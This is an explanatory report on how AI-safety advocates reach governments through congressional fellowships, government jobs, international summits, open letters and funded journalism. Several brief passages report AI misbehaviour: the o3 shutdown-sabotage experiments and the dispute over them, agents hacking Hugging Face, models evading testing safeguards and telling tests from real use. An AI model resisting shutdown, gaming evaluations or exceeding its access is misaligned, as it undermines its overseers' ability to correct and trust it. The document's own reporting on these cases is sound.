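Politico showed that the fellows had access, including seats at a closed Senate forum on AI, but it did not identify a decision that any of them changed. Blumenthal's licensing plan never became law. The offices' replies still don't fully answer the criticism, because a supervisor who lacks technical knowledge can reject a fellow's advice but may not notice what the fellow left out of a memo.

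The selection of fellows matters more here than instructions from donors. An Open Philanthropy document from August 2022 said that the fellowship would consider people who shared the funder's interest in global catastrophic risks, although it also welcomed ideological diversity. Recruiting such people will probably give Congress more advisers who worry about catastrophe than choosing AI experts at random would, even if nobody asks applicants what they believe. Some fellows nevertheless worked on very different subjects. Zwetsloot mentioned fairness audits of AI tools, technology infrastructure in Africa and a federal programme that distributed free COVID tests.

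*The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) compares Politico's findings with ordinary corporate lobbying. Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022, while Horizon spent $2.66 million in its first year as an independent non-profit. The sums are not directly comparable, because Horizon's fellows work inside the offices where lobbyists have to request meetings.

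David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, called for full disclosure of who was behind the fellows. Tax filings provide only part of that information. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* lists $7.5 million from the National Philanthropic Trust and $3.4 million from Vanguard Charitable in 2024. Both manage donor-advised funds, in which a donor recommends grants but the filing names the fund, so outsiders cannot tell whose money it was. Horizon says it refuses donations from anyone who wants to influence specific policy outcomes, but the public cannot check this without the donors' names.

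### A close-knit community

The worry about steering is more serious if the advisers come from one small social world. To study how that world forms and passes on its ideas, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) analysed four of its activities: career advising and online forums, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. They concluded that people interested in effective altruism, existential risk and longtermism (the view that improving the distant future is a moral priority) had merged into a single epistemic community.

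Ahmed and colleagues describe community life and research as supporting each other. They imagine a student who reads about superintelligence in a campus group, chooses a career to reduce the danger and joins an AI company. In her spare time she reads safety papers on the forums where she first met the ideas. Because she acquired her moral purpose and her factual beliefs together, she finds it harder to question one without the other. Members like her spread through companies, universities and policy organisations, so the community can keep contributing to debates about AI after it loses a major funder. It remained strong after the FTX Future Fund collapsed. But Ahmed and colleagues did not study rival communities in depth, so they can't show that this one is more closed than, for example, academic economics or AI ethics.

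Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* makes the charge of insularity more directly, though the outlet has its own tie to the field through its main funder, Coefficient Giving. It describes a field in which funders, researchers and company staff share offices, friendships and sometimes homes. For example, ARC's founder, Paul Christiano, had worked at OpenAI and later became head of safety at the American government's testing institute. Several METR researchers came from leading AI companies, and METR has also hired people from Coefficient.

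These ties have practical advantages. One researcher told Transformer that hiring someone he already knew was much easier than vetting a stranger, and the field moves too fast for ordinary academic review. But the ties also weaken outside scrutiny, which can let a small group mistake its own consensus for established fact. Transformer focuses mainly on research, but the same problem affects policy advice. If a Senate aide hears the same recommendation from a fellow, a think tank and a model evaluator who all rely on the same donor and read the same forums, the aide may mistake it for three independent opinions.

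A source close to Horizon told the Washington Examiner that some of its fellows were sceptical of effective altruism and of export controls. Some fellows have published essays against the more apocalyptic arguments about AI and against burdensome regulation.

### Testimony, drafts and jobs in government

Specialists can also advise officials without a fellowship. In September 2023 Jeff Alstott, an information scientist at RAND, told a Senate subcommittee about catastrophic risks from AI, especially biological ones. Senator Mitt Romney said that this and other testimony had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". Witnesses can put their arguments on the public record, but the committee chooses who testifies and decides how to use their evidence.

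Help with drafting is less visible. Alstott had written a detailed licensing proposal that April and said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. He told recipients that it was not a RAND report and asked them to keep it off the public internet. RAND later explained that the draft was unfinished. Busy staff can adapt a ready text, but opponents cannot respond to a proposal they have not seen. The secrecy also made this proposal look worse when Politico obtained the email.

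Formal advisory bodies work more openly, and a fellow can contribute to one indirectly. Young's Horizon fellow helped him with his role as a member of the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which has since employed Horizon alumni. Agencies and the White House also invite written comments from anyone. More than 10,000 arrived while the Trump administration was preparing its AI Action Plan, published in July 2025. Dean Ball, who drafted the plan, found a small share of them extremely useful, particularly specific proposals on power for data centres.

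The most direct route is for staff to take government jobs. Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, oversaw technology and national security policy in the Biden White House and later became head of RAND. In spring 2023, Open Philanthropy gave RAND more than $15 million to spend at Matheny's discretion on AI and biosecurity research. He recommended licensing to the House Science Committee that year. According to the Washington Examiner, he told colleagues in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had informed new export controls and a forthcoming executive action.

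Matheny knew the officials, their timetable and the kind of analysis they could use. This experience also creates possible conflicts of interest. In September 2023 he joined Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, while RAND was advising the government on AI. RAND said it had reviewed the position and that he had no financial interest. He left the trust that December. He was still RAND's president after the administration he had served ended, according to a RAND (2026) announcement from October.

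Ball followed a similar path on the political right. He was a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center before he joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy in 2025. In Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan*, he said that his office controlled no budget and could not give agencies orders. His influence came from writing the plan. When two departments wanted different wording, he decided between them. He sent each agency only the passages that concerned it, partly to avoid leaks and delay, and visited agencies to win their support.

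The finished plan had more than 90 recommendations, and Ball had done most of the research before he entered government. He thought the White House was a poor place to develop new ideas because its staff work to very short deadlines. This fits Kingdon's account of policy windows and suggests that a think tank may influence a government most through the work its researchers do before they take government jobs.

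Ball left after a few months because he lacked the established relationships inside the agencies that carrying out the plan required. According to Ball's *Biography*, he then became a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation and a visiting fellow at the Heritage Foundation, two right-leaning think tanks, and advised METR and other groups. In July 2026 he joined OpenAI. Republic World's *Who Is Dean Ball?* quotes him describing his new team's task as helping the company's leaders "shape frontier AI policy".

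OpenAI hired the man who had drafted the government's AI strategy a year earlier. The Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), a critical profile by a group that tracks such moves, listed him in August as both an OpenAI executive and a non-resident fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation. Readers of the think tank's work on AI policy would need to know about both jobs. His case also shows that experts who leave government do not necessarily return to independent research, and companies can pay more than any institute.

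### Placements after January 2025

Horizon continued to place fellows after Donald Trump returned to office. By November 2025 it had placed nine in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, according to the Washington Examiner. The newspaper did not give a period for these figures, so they may include placements from before the election, but they show that the programme had working relationships with Republicans. The Heritage Foundation and the Foundation for American Innovation have also taken Horizon fellows.

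One Republican who hosted a Horizon fellow was Senator Jim Banks of Indiana. During the fellow's time there, his office wrote letters with the office of Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, raising concerns about the chipmaker Nvidia's relationship with China. In August 2025 Banks introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American customers priority over foreign ones for advanced chips. Senators added it to their version of the annual defence bill, but the final law left it out. Banks's office did not answer when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped to write the bill.

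The bill shows that export controls can attract both AI safety advocates and Republicans, whatever part the fellow played in it. Many people who fear catastrophic AI support the controls because they worry about how China would use the technology. Republican national security hawks support them to keep an American military advantage. Neither reason requires anyone to test a model before release, so a fellow can succeed in such an office without advancing the testing norm.

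Access to the executive branch changed more. Former staff told Ball that the science office had employed about 150 people under Biden, and he estimated it had 25 or 30 when he left. A smaller office has fewer places for outside specialists, although each person in it may have more influence. Ball also described interviews that tested whether a candidate could predict the president's position on an issue and argue for it. A technical expert who didn't understand the president's politics would probably struggle to get such a post.

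Horizon has continued to send people to the executive branch. Its 2026 AI Rapid Response Fellowship places experienced professionals there as soon as possible. According to its call for the 2027 cohort, alumni now work in several places, including the State Department and the Department of War. Fellows who join an agency have to follow its priorities, though, which can change while they are there. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that officials at the American testing institute, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, have been reporting informally to a White House office.

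## What do conferences and international summits achieve?

Meetings on AI safety have given governments shared wording, a regular scientific report and a network of testing bodies, but no enforceable rules. Safety dominated the first government summit in 2023, but the focus shifted towards investment and access as other countries hosted later summits. Attention to safety returned in the autumn of 2026, mostly at meetings outside the original series.

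Delegates at a conference or summit have to accept or reject particular wording in front of their peers, whereas readers can ignore a paper. The signatures then show everyone else who agreed. A fixed date also helps officials who have been asking for a new office or a budget, because a minister who will be on stage in three weeks needs something to announce. Participants can also set up a body to continue the work afterwards.

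### Puerto Rico and Asilomar

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, then less than a year old, held a long-weekend conference in San Juan for about 80 people. Jaan Tallinn and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) helped fund and organise it. According to the institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), the scientific committee included the three founders of DeepMind and senior researchers from Google and Microsoft. To encourage candour, the organisers admitted no journalists and promised not to share anyone's remarks without permission.

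Only part of the programme dealt with catastrophe. Economists discussed jobs, lawyers discussed who should pay when a self-driving car kills someone, and a Sunday session covered whether an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, was science or fiction. This range of topics gave people who might have avoided a conference solely about AI catastrophe other reasons to attend.

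The participants produced a list of research priorities and an open letter calling for AI that is "robust and beneficial". CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) counted more than 70 early signatories, among them DeepMind's founders and the president of AAAI, a leading scientific society for AI. The total later passed 8,000. Within days Elon Musk, who had spoken at the conference, promised $10 million for research, which the institute distributed as grants. The letter was mild enough to sign without believing in catastrophic risk. This helped it attract signatures, but it also means a signature reveals little about what the signatory feared.

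Several participants later became important, including Paul Christiano, who founded ARC. Musk and Ilya Sutskever helped found OpenAI that December. The conference deserves little credit for these careers, since the organisers had chosen people who were already prominent or interested in the subject. But it let them meet before they ran competing organisations.

A follow-up conference was held in January 2017 at Asilomar, the Californian conference centre where biologists had agreed on precautions for DNA research in 1975. Participants voted on draft principles, and the organisers kept the 23 with at least 90% support. One is that developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. Another is that planning against catastrophic risks should be in proportion to their expected impact. The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) lists 5,720 signatures and describes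 the principles as among the most influential of their kind.

The Asilomar principles appear most clearly in government texts in California, where the legislature endorsed them in a 2018 resolution and recited all 23 in *California ACR 96* (2023). Such resolutions express an opinion and impose no obligations. The connection is looser elsewhere. Governments wrote of "robust" AI in the OECD's 2019 principles and of "catastrophic" harm at Bletchley in 2023, but officials could have taken these ordinary words from many places. Belfield noted that more than a dozen other sets of principles followed Asilomar, which could reflect its influence or a general fashion for writing principles. The two conferences probably did more to make the subject respectable among the researchers whom governments later consulted than to shape government texts.

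### How the summit agenda changed

Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, held the first government summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and focused it mainly on the risks of the most capable models. ARC, RAND and the Future of Life Institute attended, as did critics of the field such as the AI Now Institute. As organisers hope, the date prompted governments to announce new plans. Sunak announced Britain's testing institute a few days beforehand, and the American government announced its own during the summit.

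Later hosts kept the series going but changed its subject.

| Summit | Place of safety on the agenda | Who signed the main declaration | Main promises |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley, November 2023 | Nearly all of it | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China | A scientific report and further summits; a smaller group, without China, also backed government testing of new models |
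| AI Seoul Summit, May 2024 | One of three themes, with innovation and inclusion | Ten countries and the EU at leaders' level, and 27 countries and the EU at ministers' level; China signed neither text | A network of institutes, work on risk thresholds, and safety frameworks from 16 companies |
| AI Action Summit, Paris, February 2025 | Part of one theme out of five | About 60 countries, including China and India but not the United States or Britain | Open, inclusive and sustainable AI, and money for public-interest projects |
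| AI Impact Summit, Delhi, February 2026 | One of seven working groups | More than 80 countries, including the United States, China and Britain | Wider access to AI and voluntary sharing of tools |
| Geneva AI Summit, June 2027 (planned) | Shares one of two priorities with trust and responsibility | Not yet held | Not yet held |

The sharpest break came in Paris, where the American vice-president, JD Vance, told delegates that he had come to discuss AI opportunity and not AI safety. Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in France at the same summit. In Delhi, Indian ministers counted more than $200 billion in investment pledges. Companies had promised in Seoul to say which dangers would make them stop, but in Delhi they promised to share data about how people use AI and to test their models in more languages.

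A country could refuse to sign a declaration without rejecting safety. Britain did not sign the Paris text, saying that it gave too little practical detail on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. The United States signed again in Delhi, but this is weak evidence that it had changed its position, because signatories committed to very little. The number of signatories roughly tripled between Bletchley and Delhi while the commitments on dangerous models became weaker, so that number is a poor measure of a summit's success.

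These changes happened because the series has no permanent secretariat, so each host picks the title and writes the agenda, and because most countries do not build frontier models. Their governments can do little about how a Californian company tests its next system, but they can bargain for investment, computing power and models that work in their own languages. Many of them also see access as a matter of safety. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, made this argument to Goldberg in *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation*, saying that risks also arise wherever people use AI without adequate safeguards or an understanding of local conditions.

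Switzerland's plans continue the compromise. The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) gives the theme as "Bridging Innovation and Trust" and lists two priorities, prosperity and the trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI. The main event should cost about 6 million Swiss francs, and the government says sponsors will have no say over the agenda. NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026) puts the meeting on 21 and 22 June, next to the UN's annual AI for Good conference. The United Arab Emirates will host in 2028, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026).

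The summits are also getting further apart. Seoul came six months after Bletchley, Paris nine months after Seoul, and Delhi a year after Paris. Geneva will come 16 months after Delhi. An official who misses one summit now has to wait much longer for the next, and companies may release several generations of models in between.

### Safety returns in the autumn of 2026

Governments were already discussing AI before the Geneva meeting. Gill told Goldberg that 135 countries mentioned AI in their speeches at the UN General Assembly in September, compared with nearly 50 in 2025 and three in 2017. He also said that AI models had hacked into websites and acted against the goals people had given them.

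On 21 September the leaders of Finland and Norway published a joint appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which cited recent cases of AI systems getting around testing safeguards. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that 22 leaders initially endorsed it. They wanted developers to make testing before release mandatory and to give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They also asked UN members to consider an institution that would set standards and convene governments when a model crosses an agreed level of capability. The appeal's language on testing was stronger than that of any previous summit declaration, but it was not binding, and the United States, China, Britain and France were not among the signatories. By late November, 32 states and the European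 Commission had signed, according to Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*.

Macron, whose 2025 summit had moved the series away from safety, then held a smaller meeting on safety. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026) describes about 50 participants on 9 November, including eight foreign leaders, the American treasury secretary and executives from seven companies. The signatories of the resulting Paris Call promised a common method for evaluating frontier models and a public collection of the results that are safe to publish. Developers also agreed to create ways to shut down their systems. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the companies' Seoul commitments among the efforts that laid the groundwork, but not the declarations from Paris in 2025 or from Delhi.

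Two weeks later the UN and Barbados co-hosted a special summit in Bridgetown. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, urged governments to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. Participants also proposed that countries in the same region share computing power. The hosts' closing statement was a political appeal, and Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* found no firm funding in it and no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing. Guterres hopes donors will pledge about $3 billion to a fund for building AI capacity in poorer countries, but the statement named no donors.

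Incidents seem to have revived interest in AI safety more than the summits did. The earlier meetings still made the response quicker, because officials already had terms for discussing evaluations, frameworks and thresholds, and several countries had an institute that could advise them.

### What continued between summits

The summits' most regular product is the International AI Safety Report. Governments at the Bletchley summit asked Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to lead a review of the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it creates and how to reduce them. An interim version came out just before the Seoul summit, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. About 100 experts contributed to each full edition. Around 30 countries and several international organisations nominated an advisory panel to comment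 on drafts, but Bengio and his writers decide what the text says.

The report does not recommend policies, so governments with opposing policies can support it, but this also limits how much it can do for a particular norm. In 2026, for example, the report warned that models had become better at telling a test from real use, which makes reassuring results from pre-release tests less reliable. It left others to say whether testers should have more access or developers should wait longer before releasing models.

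Each edition of the International AI Safety Report has appeared shortly before a summit, regardless of the host's agenda, and two shorter updates came out in late 2025 because the evidence was changing too fast for an annual report. The report depends heavily on Britain, whose government pays for the secretariat at its AI Security Institute. The United States took part in the first edition but did not back the second. The UN's new scientific panel on AI may become a rival, since more countries may regard it as their own.

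The network of AI safety institutes grew out of the Seoul summit. *Navigating Trump's AI Strategy* (Haven, 2024) lists ten members at its first meeting, held in San Francisco in November 2024: the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea and Singapore. Donald Trump had won the presidential election two weeks earlier. Haven doubted that his administration would stay in the network, and suggested presenting it as a place to share testing methods rather than a source of regulation.

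In December 2025, the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. They dropped "safety" from the name, and Britain became the network's coordinator. By then, the institutes had run several joint tests, in which they tried the same models in different languages and compared their methods. These tests help small institutes learn from larger ones, but they do not give the network power over developers, and China is not a member. The network still has a role, because the signatories of the Paris Call chose to build their common evaluation method partly on its work.

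Scientists have kept up a separate channel with China through the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which the non-profit Safe AI Forum convenes. Leading participants include Bengio, the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao and the Berkeley professor Stuart Russell, who also helped organise the Puerto Rico conference. The first dialogue took place in England in October 2023, shortly before the Bletchley summit. Others followed in Beijing and Venice in 2024 and in Shanghai in 2025. In Beijing, the participants proposed red lines that no AI system should cross, such as copying or improving itself without human approval, or helping someone build weapons of mass destruction.

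Participants in the dialogues between the United States and China sign statements as individuals, so they can agree on wording that their governments would take months to negotiate, and their meetings can continue after a change of president. It also means that neither government has to act on what they write. The two countries have since moved to set up an AI hotline, but there is no public evidence that the dialogues led to it. The statements are clearer evidence of the dialogues' value, because they show that prominent scientists in both countries describe the worst dangers in much the same way.

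### Which promises did governments and companies keep?

Critics say that summits produce statements nobody enforces, and the latest texts support this criticism. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) points out that the communiqué on the Paris Call contains no timetable or penalties. The French safety group CeSIA thinks the call lacks enforcement power, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026).

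The older promises have a mixed record. Governments delivered the scientific report and the network. Most of the companies that had promised in Seoul to publish safety frameworks did so by the Paris summit, although the quality varied. Ministers in Seoul also said they would work on thresholds at which a model's risks become severe, with proposals to discuss before Paris. The Paris declaration set no such thresholds, and in September 2026 the Finnish and Norwegian leaders were still asking for an institution that could act on them. The government testing planned at Bletchley has worked only when developers agree to it. Anthropic, for example, declined to submit a model to Britain's institute.

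The promises that people kept each gave a job to an identifiable person, company or agency that could finish it by a certain date without waiting for everyone else. None required a company to hold back a product. Thresholds, by contrast, needed many governments to agree on a number or a test that might one day stop a release. On this evidence, the public collection of test results has a better chance than the Paris Call's promise to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm across borders, because clarifying liability requires changes to national law.

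Two leaders have suggested ways to add pressure without a treaty. According to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*, Macron told the Bridgetown summit by video that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the Paris Call, and argued that companies should have to accept its principles before selling in a market. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, wants the power to switch off an AI system to be a condition of buying it. The EU could probably impose such a condition alone, because few developers would give up its market, but Barbados would need other buyers to insist on the same terms.

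Guterres's one-year deadline expires in November 2027. The Geneva summit, five months earlier, gives officials a date to work towards. But Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will have to decide whether to press governments for an answer.

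## How do the groups use the media and open letters?

Advocates use open letters, books, funded journalism and well-timed research to persuade officials to take AI risk seriously. These efforts have often received wide coverage and sometimes a response from a head of government, but no leading developer has halted its work because of a letter. In September 2026, one researcher's resignation brought their arguments the largest audience so far and led to accusations that a small network had planned the whole campaign.

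### Four ways to reach officials through the press

An open letter relies on its signatories for influence. A minister who cannot judge a technical argument can still see that a Nobel laureate or a company's chief scientist endorses it, and reporters get a simple story with famous names. Organisers who want many signatories have to keep the demands modest, because each extra demand gives someone a reason not to sign.

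A book or scenario gives its authors room for a full argument, and many politicians find a story about the future easier to remember than a set of test results. Publication also brings invitations to podcasts and television, where the authors can reach people who will never read the book.

Funding journalism works more slowly than open letters. Donors cover a reporter's salary or the cost of an investigation, which lets the newsroom publish more about AI than it could otherwise afford. Officials then read the coverage in outlets they already follow.

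Researchers can also present a study in a way that newspapers will want to report. In May 2025 the non-profit Palisade Research said that OpenAI's o3 model had sabotaged a shutdown script in 7 of 100 runs, despite an instruction to allow the shutdown. Newspapers in several countries covered the claim. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind later found that o3 complied once the instructions made clear that shutdown took priority over finishing the task. Palisade responded with new tests in which some models still resisted. A politician who saw only the first headline would not have known that researchers disputed whether o3 was resisting control or had received confusing instructions.

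### The two letters of 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The institute called on governments to impose a moratorium if developers refused. Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak were among more than 1,000 early signatories, and the total later passed 30,000. The organisers did not check every name at first, and the list briefly included a false signature for China's president, Xi Jinping.

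News outlets around the world covered the letter, but no major developer announced a pause. Musk started an AI company, xAI, the same year. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and other AI ethics researchers objected that the letter focused on imagined future systems while companies were already exploiting workers and concentrating power. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), refused to sign because he thought a six-month pause was far too short.

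The clearest official response came from 12 members of the European Parliament who were working on the EU's AI Act. In April, they wrote that they disagreed with the letter's more alarmist passages but agreed that powerful AI needed political attention. They asked the American president and the president of the European Commission to convene a world summit.

The Center for AI Safety took the opposite approach in May, publishing a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement proposed no policy, so people who disagreed about a pause could all sign it. The more than 350 initial signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had just left Google.

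Rishi Sunak said the British government was looking at the issue very carefully, and eight days after the statement he announced the summit that met at Bletchley Park. In September Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, quoted the statement in her annual address to the European Parliament. The statement therefore reached the highest level of government, but this doesn't show that it caused the summit. Sunak had already discussed existential risk with the heads of the same three companies the week before it appeared.

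### A scenario and a bestseller

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes month by month how an imaginary American company might automate its own research. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote it with four co-authors at the AI Futures Project, a non-profit. In one of its two endings, the company keeps racing against China and its AI eventually kills almost everyone. In the other, the company slows down and switches to models whose reasoning people can follow.

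That May, Vice-President JD Vance told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that he had read the scenario. He did not conclude that the United States should slow down. He asked whether China would stop if the United States paused, and worried about falling behind.

The title also ties the argument to a date. The authors considered 2027 the single most likely year for the crucial advances, but their median estimates were somewhat later. Critics may still treat an uneventful 2027 as a refutation.

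In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, argue more bluntly that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, and they want an international agreement to prevent it. The book became a *New York Times* bestseller, though sales don't measure how many readers changed their minds.

Commenters on Transformer's article about the field's insularity disagreed about such efforts. One cited the book as proof that researchers do try to reach the public. Another thought that books like it present the field's assumptions without explaining them in terms outsiders understand, and recommended telling stories about people AI has already harmed.

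Some advocates also feared that appealing to a mass audience would damage their credibility with experts. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the writer Jasmine Sun describes long arguments over whether to work with the broadcaster Tucker Carlson or Senator Bernie Sanders. Technocratic members of the movement worried that making AI safety a mass cause would be destructive. By September 2026, Soares had appeared on Carlson's show and Kokotajlo on Joe Rogan's podcast.

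### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had hacked the company Hugging Face, employees of the leading developers published their own letter. *Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list made that day, shows 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. The named signatories included Dario Amodei, four of Anthropic's other co-founders, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division.

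The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) warned that AI companies might soon automate their own research and that the resulting systems could improve too fast for people to understand or control. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for pacing that work. They did not yet ask anyone to slow down. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, explains that a company slowing down alone could lose ground to less careful rivals. A slowdown would therefore need common rules and someone to verify that companies followed them.

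The wording made the letter easier to sign than the one from 2023. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi attributes this to the organisers separating preparation from action, writing "pacing" where earlier campaigners had written "pause", and not spelling out the full danger.

As with the Puerto Rico letter of 2015, readers could tell little from a signature about what the signatory believed. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes signatories' comments. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred a plan to a panicked reaction. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted companies to start designing them without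 waiting for the government.

Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter. In its endorsement, which thezvi reproduces, OpenAI said that the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future" and that the company hoped to contribute to work led by the American government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar point in a podcast, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Both companies thus supported an idea that would restrain them, but neither committed to a slower schedule in its endorsement.

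Amodei went further on 12 September with an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all supported him. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that Donald Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", while China's *Global Times* saw the proposal as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. The signatories had therefore asked for help from a government that opposed the purpose of the tools. According to thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei has since written a second essay that names five elements he considers the minimum for an effective law. This request is more specific than the letter's, and a legislator could turn it into a bill.

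### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September, four days before Amodei's first essay, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had worked before, were racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". The post passed 100 million views within days.

People more senior than Coxon had said much the same to far smaller audiences. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 got 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 got about 1 million (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*). Colleagues supported Coxon publicly. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. Within about two days, Ted Cruz, a Republican senator, had called the risk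 "scary as hell", and a former British Treasury minister had proposed a treaty on superintelligence. Sanders cited Coxon in a letter inviting senators to a private briefing.

Coxon's warning was a prediction about what competition would make companies do, not a disclosure of a hidden accident or secret document. According to *Follow the Power*, a hostile account by amuse, he answered "No, not yet" when *WIRED* asked whether Anthropic was cutting corners. The warning's value therefore depended on his judgement and on whether better-informed colleagues agreed with him. In that respect, the public support from Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic, was stronger evidence than Coxon's resignation.

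Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left Anthropic two months before any of his shares would vest, which made it harder to accuse him of promoting the company. He still owned shares in OpenAI.

Lichtenberg suggests two reasons the post spread so widely. The first is that many Americans had already turned against new data centres, which made them readier to believe the worst of AI companies. The second is what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which people find a claim more plausible each time they hear it, so more of them repeat it. Because a cascade can spread a false warning as easily as a true one, officials could reasonably take the number of views as a sign of public interest, but it was a poor guide to the danger.

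### How the Tarbell Center funds journalism

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism tries to increase coverage of AI between such bursts of attention. Its main programme places early-career journalists in major newsrooms for 12 months, according to the charity directory entry *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*. The centre pays the journalists with donors' money, and the newsrooms decide what to publish. Hosts have included Bloomberg, the *Guardian*, NBC News and *TIME*.

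Most of the Tarbell Center's best-known donors also fund AI safety work. The Civic Tech Field Guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* lists Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Future of Life Institute and the EA Infrastructure Fund, which supports effective altruist projects. It also lists several donors outside this group, such as the foundation of economist Robert Shiller and his wife Virginia.

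The centre also makes grants for individual reporting projects. Creative Writing News says that recipients keep complete control of their reporting and that donors have no influence on editorial decisions. The panel of journalists that evaluates applications has included Casey Newton, who founded the technology newsletter Platformer, Sharon Weinberger of the *Wall Street Journal*, and Shakeel Hashim, who edits Transformer, itself a Tarbell project. Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics* discloses this tie and says that the publication is editorially independent of its funders. The panel protects applicants from direct pressure by donors, but with Hashim as a member it is not fully independent of the centre.

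The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* objects that donors who fear AI are paying to put reporters in newsrooms, where the reporters publish stories that amplify those fears. Newsrooms' editorial control only partly answers this objection. An editor can reject a biased article, but donors have already influenced a newspaper's coverage if it has two reporters on AI and none on, say, water pollution. The centre also chooses whom to train and which subjects qualify for a grant.

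Newsrooms accept similar money for other subjects. The Gates Foundation, for example, has long supported the *Guardian*'s coverage of global development. Readers can take such funding into account if the newspaper mentions it beside the article, but few will look up a fellow's sponsor. To show that the funding biases coverage as well as adding to it, a critic would have to compare the fellows' articles with those by other reporters on the same desk.

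Like congressional fellows, these journalists may get permanent jobs with their hosts and can then keep covering AI when there is no high-profile resignation to report.

### Do messages about AI risk change people's minds?

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate harms or emphasised its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. This is evidence against the common concern, shared by Deborah Raji, that talk of extinction draws attention away from bias and lost privacy, at least among the public.

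Participants in all the groups worried much more about immediate harms than about extinction. This gives some support to the Transformer reader's call for more stories about people AI has already hurt. Advocates may find it easier to begin with a harm that voters recognise, but they then risk winning support for a policy other than the one they want.

The experiments show that people were more worried shortly after seeing the headlines, but not that anyone remained more worried a month later. A funder therefore cannot use them to judge whether a media campaign has a lasting effect.

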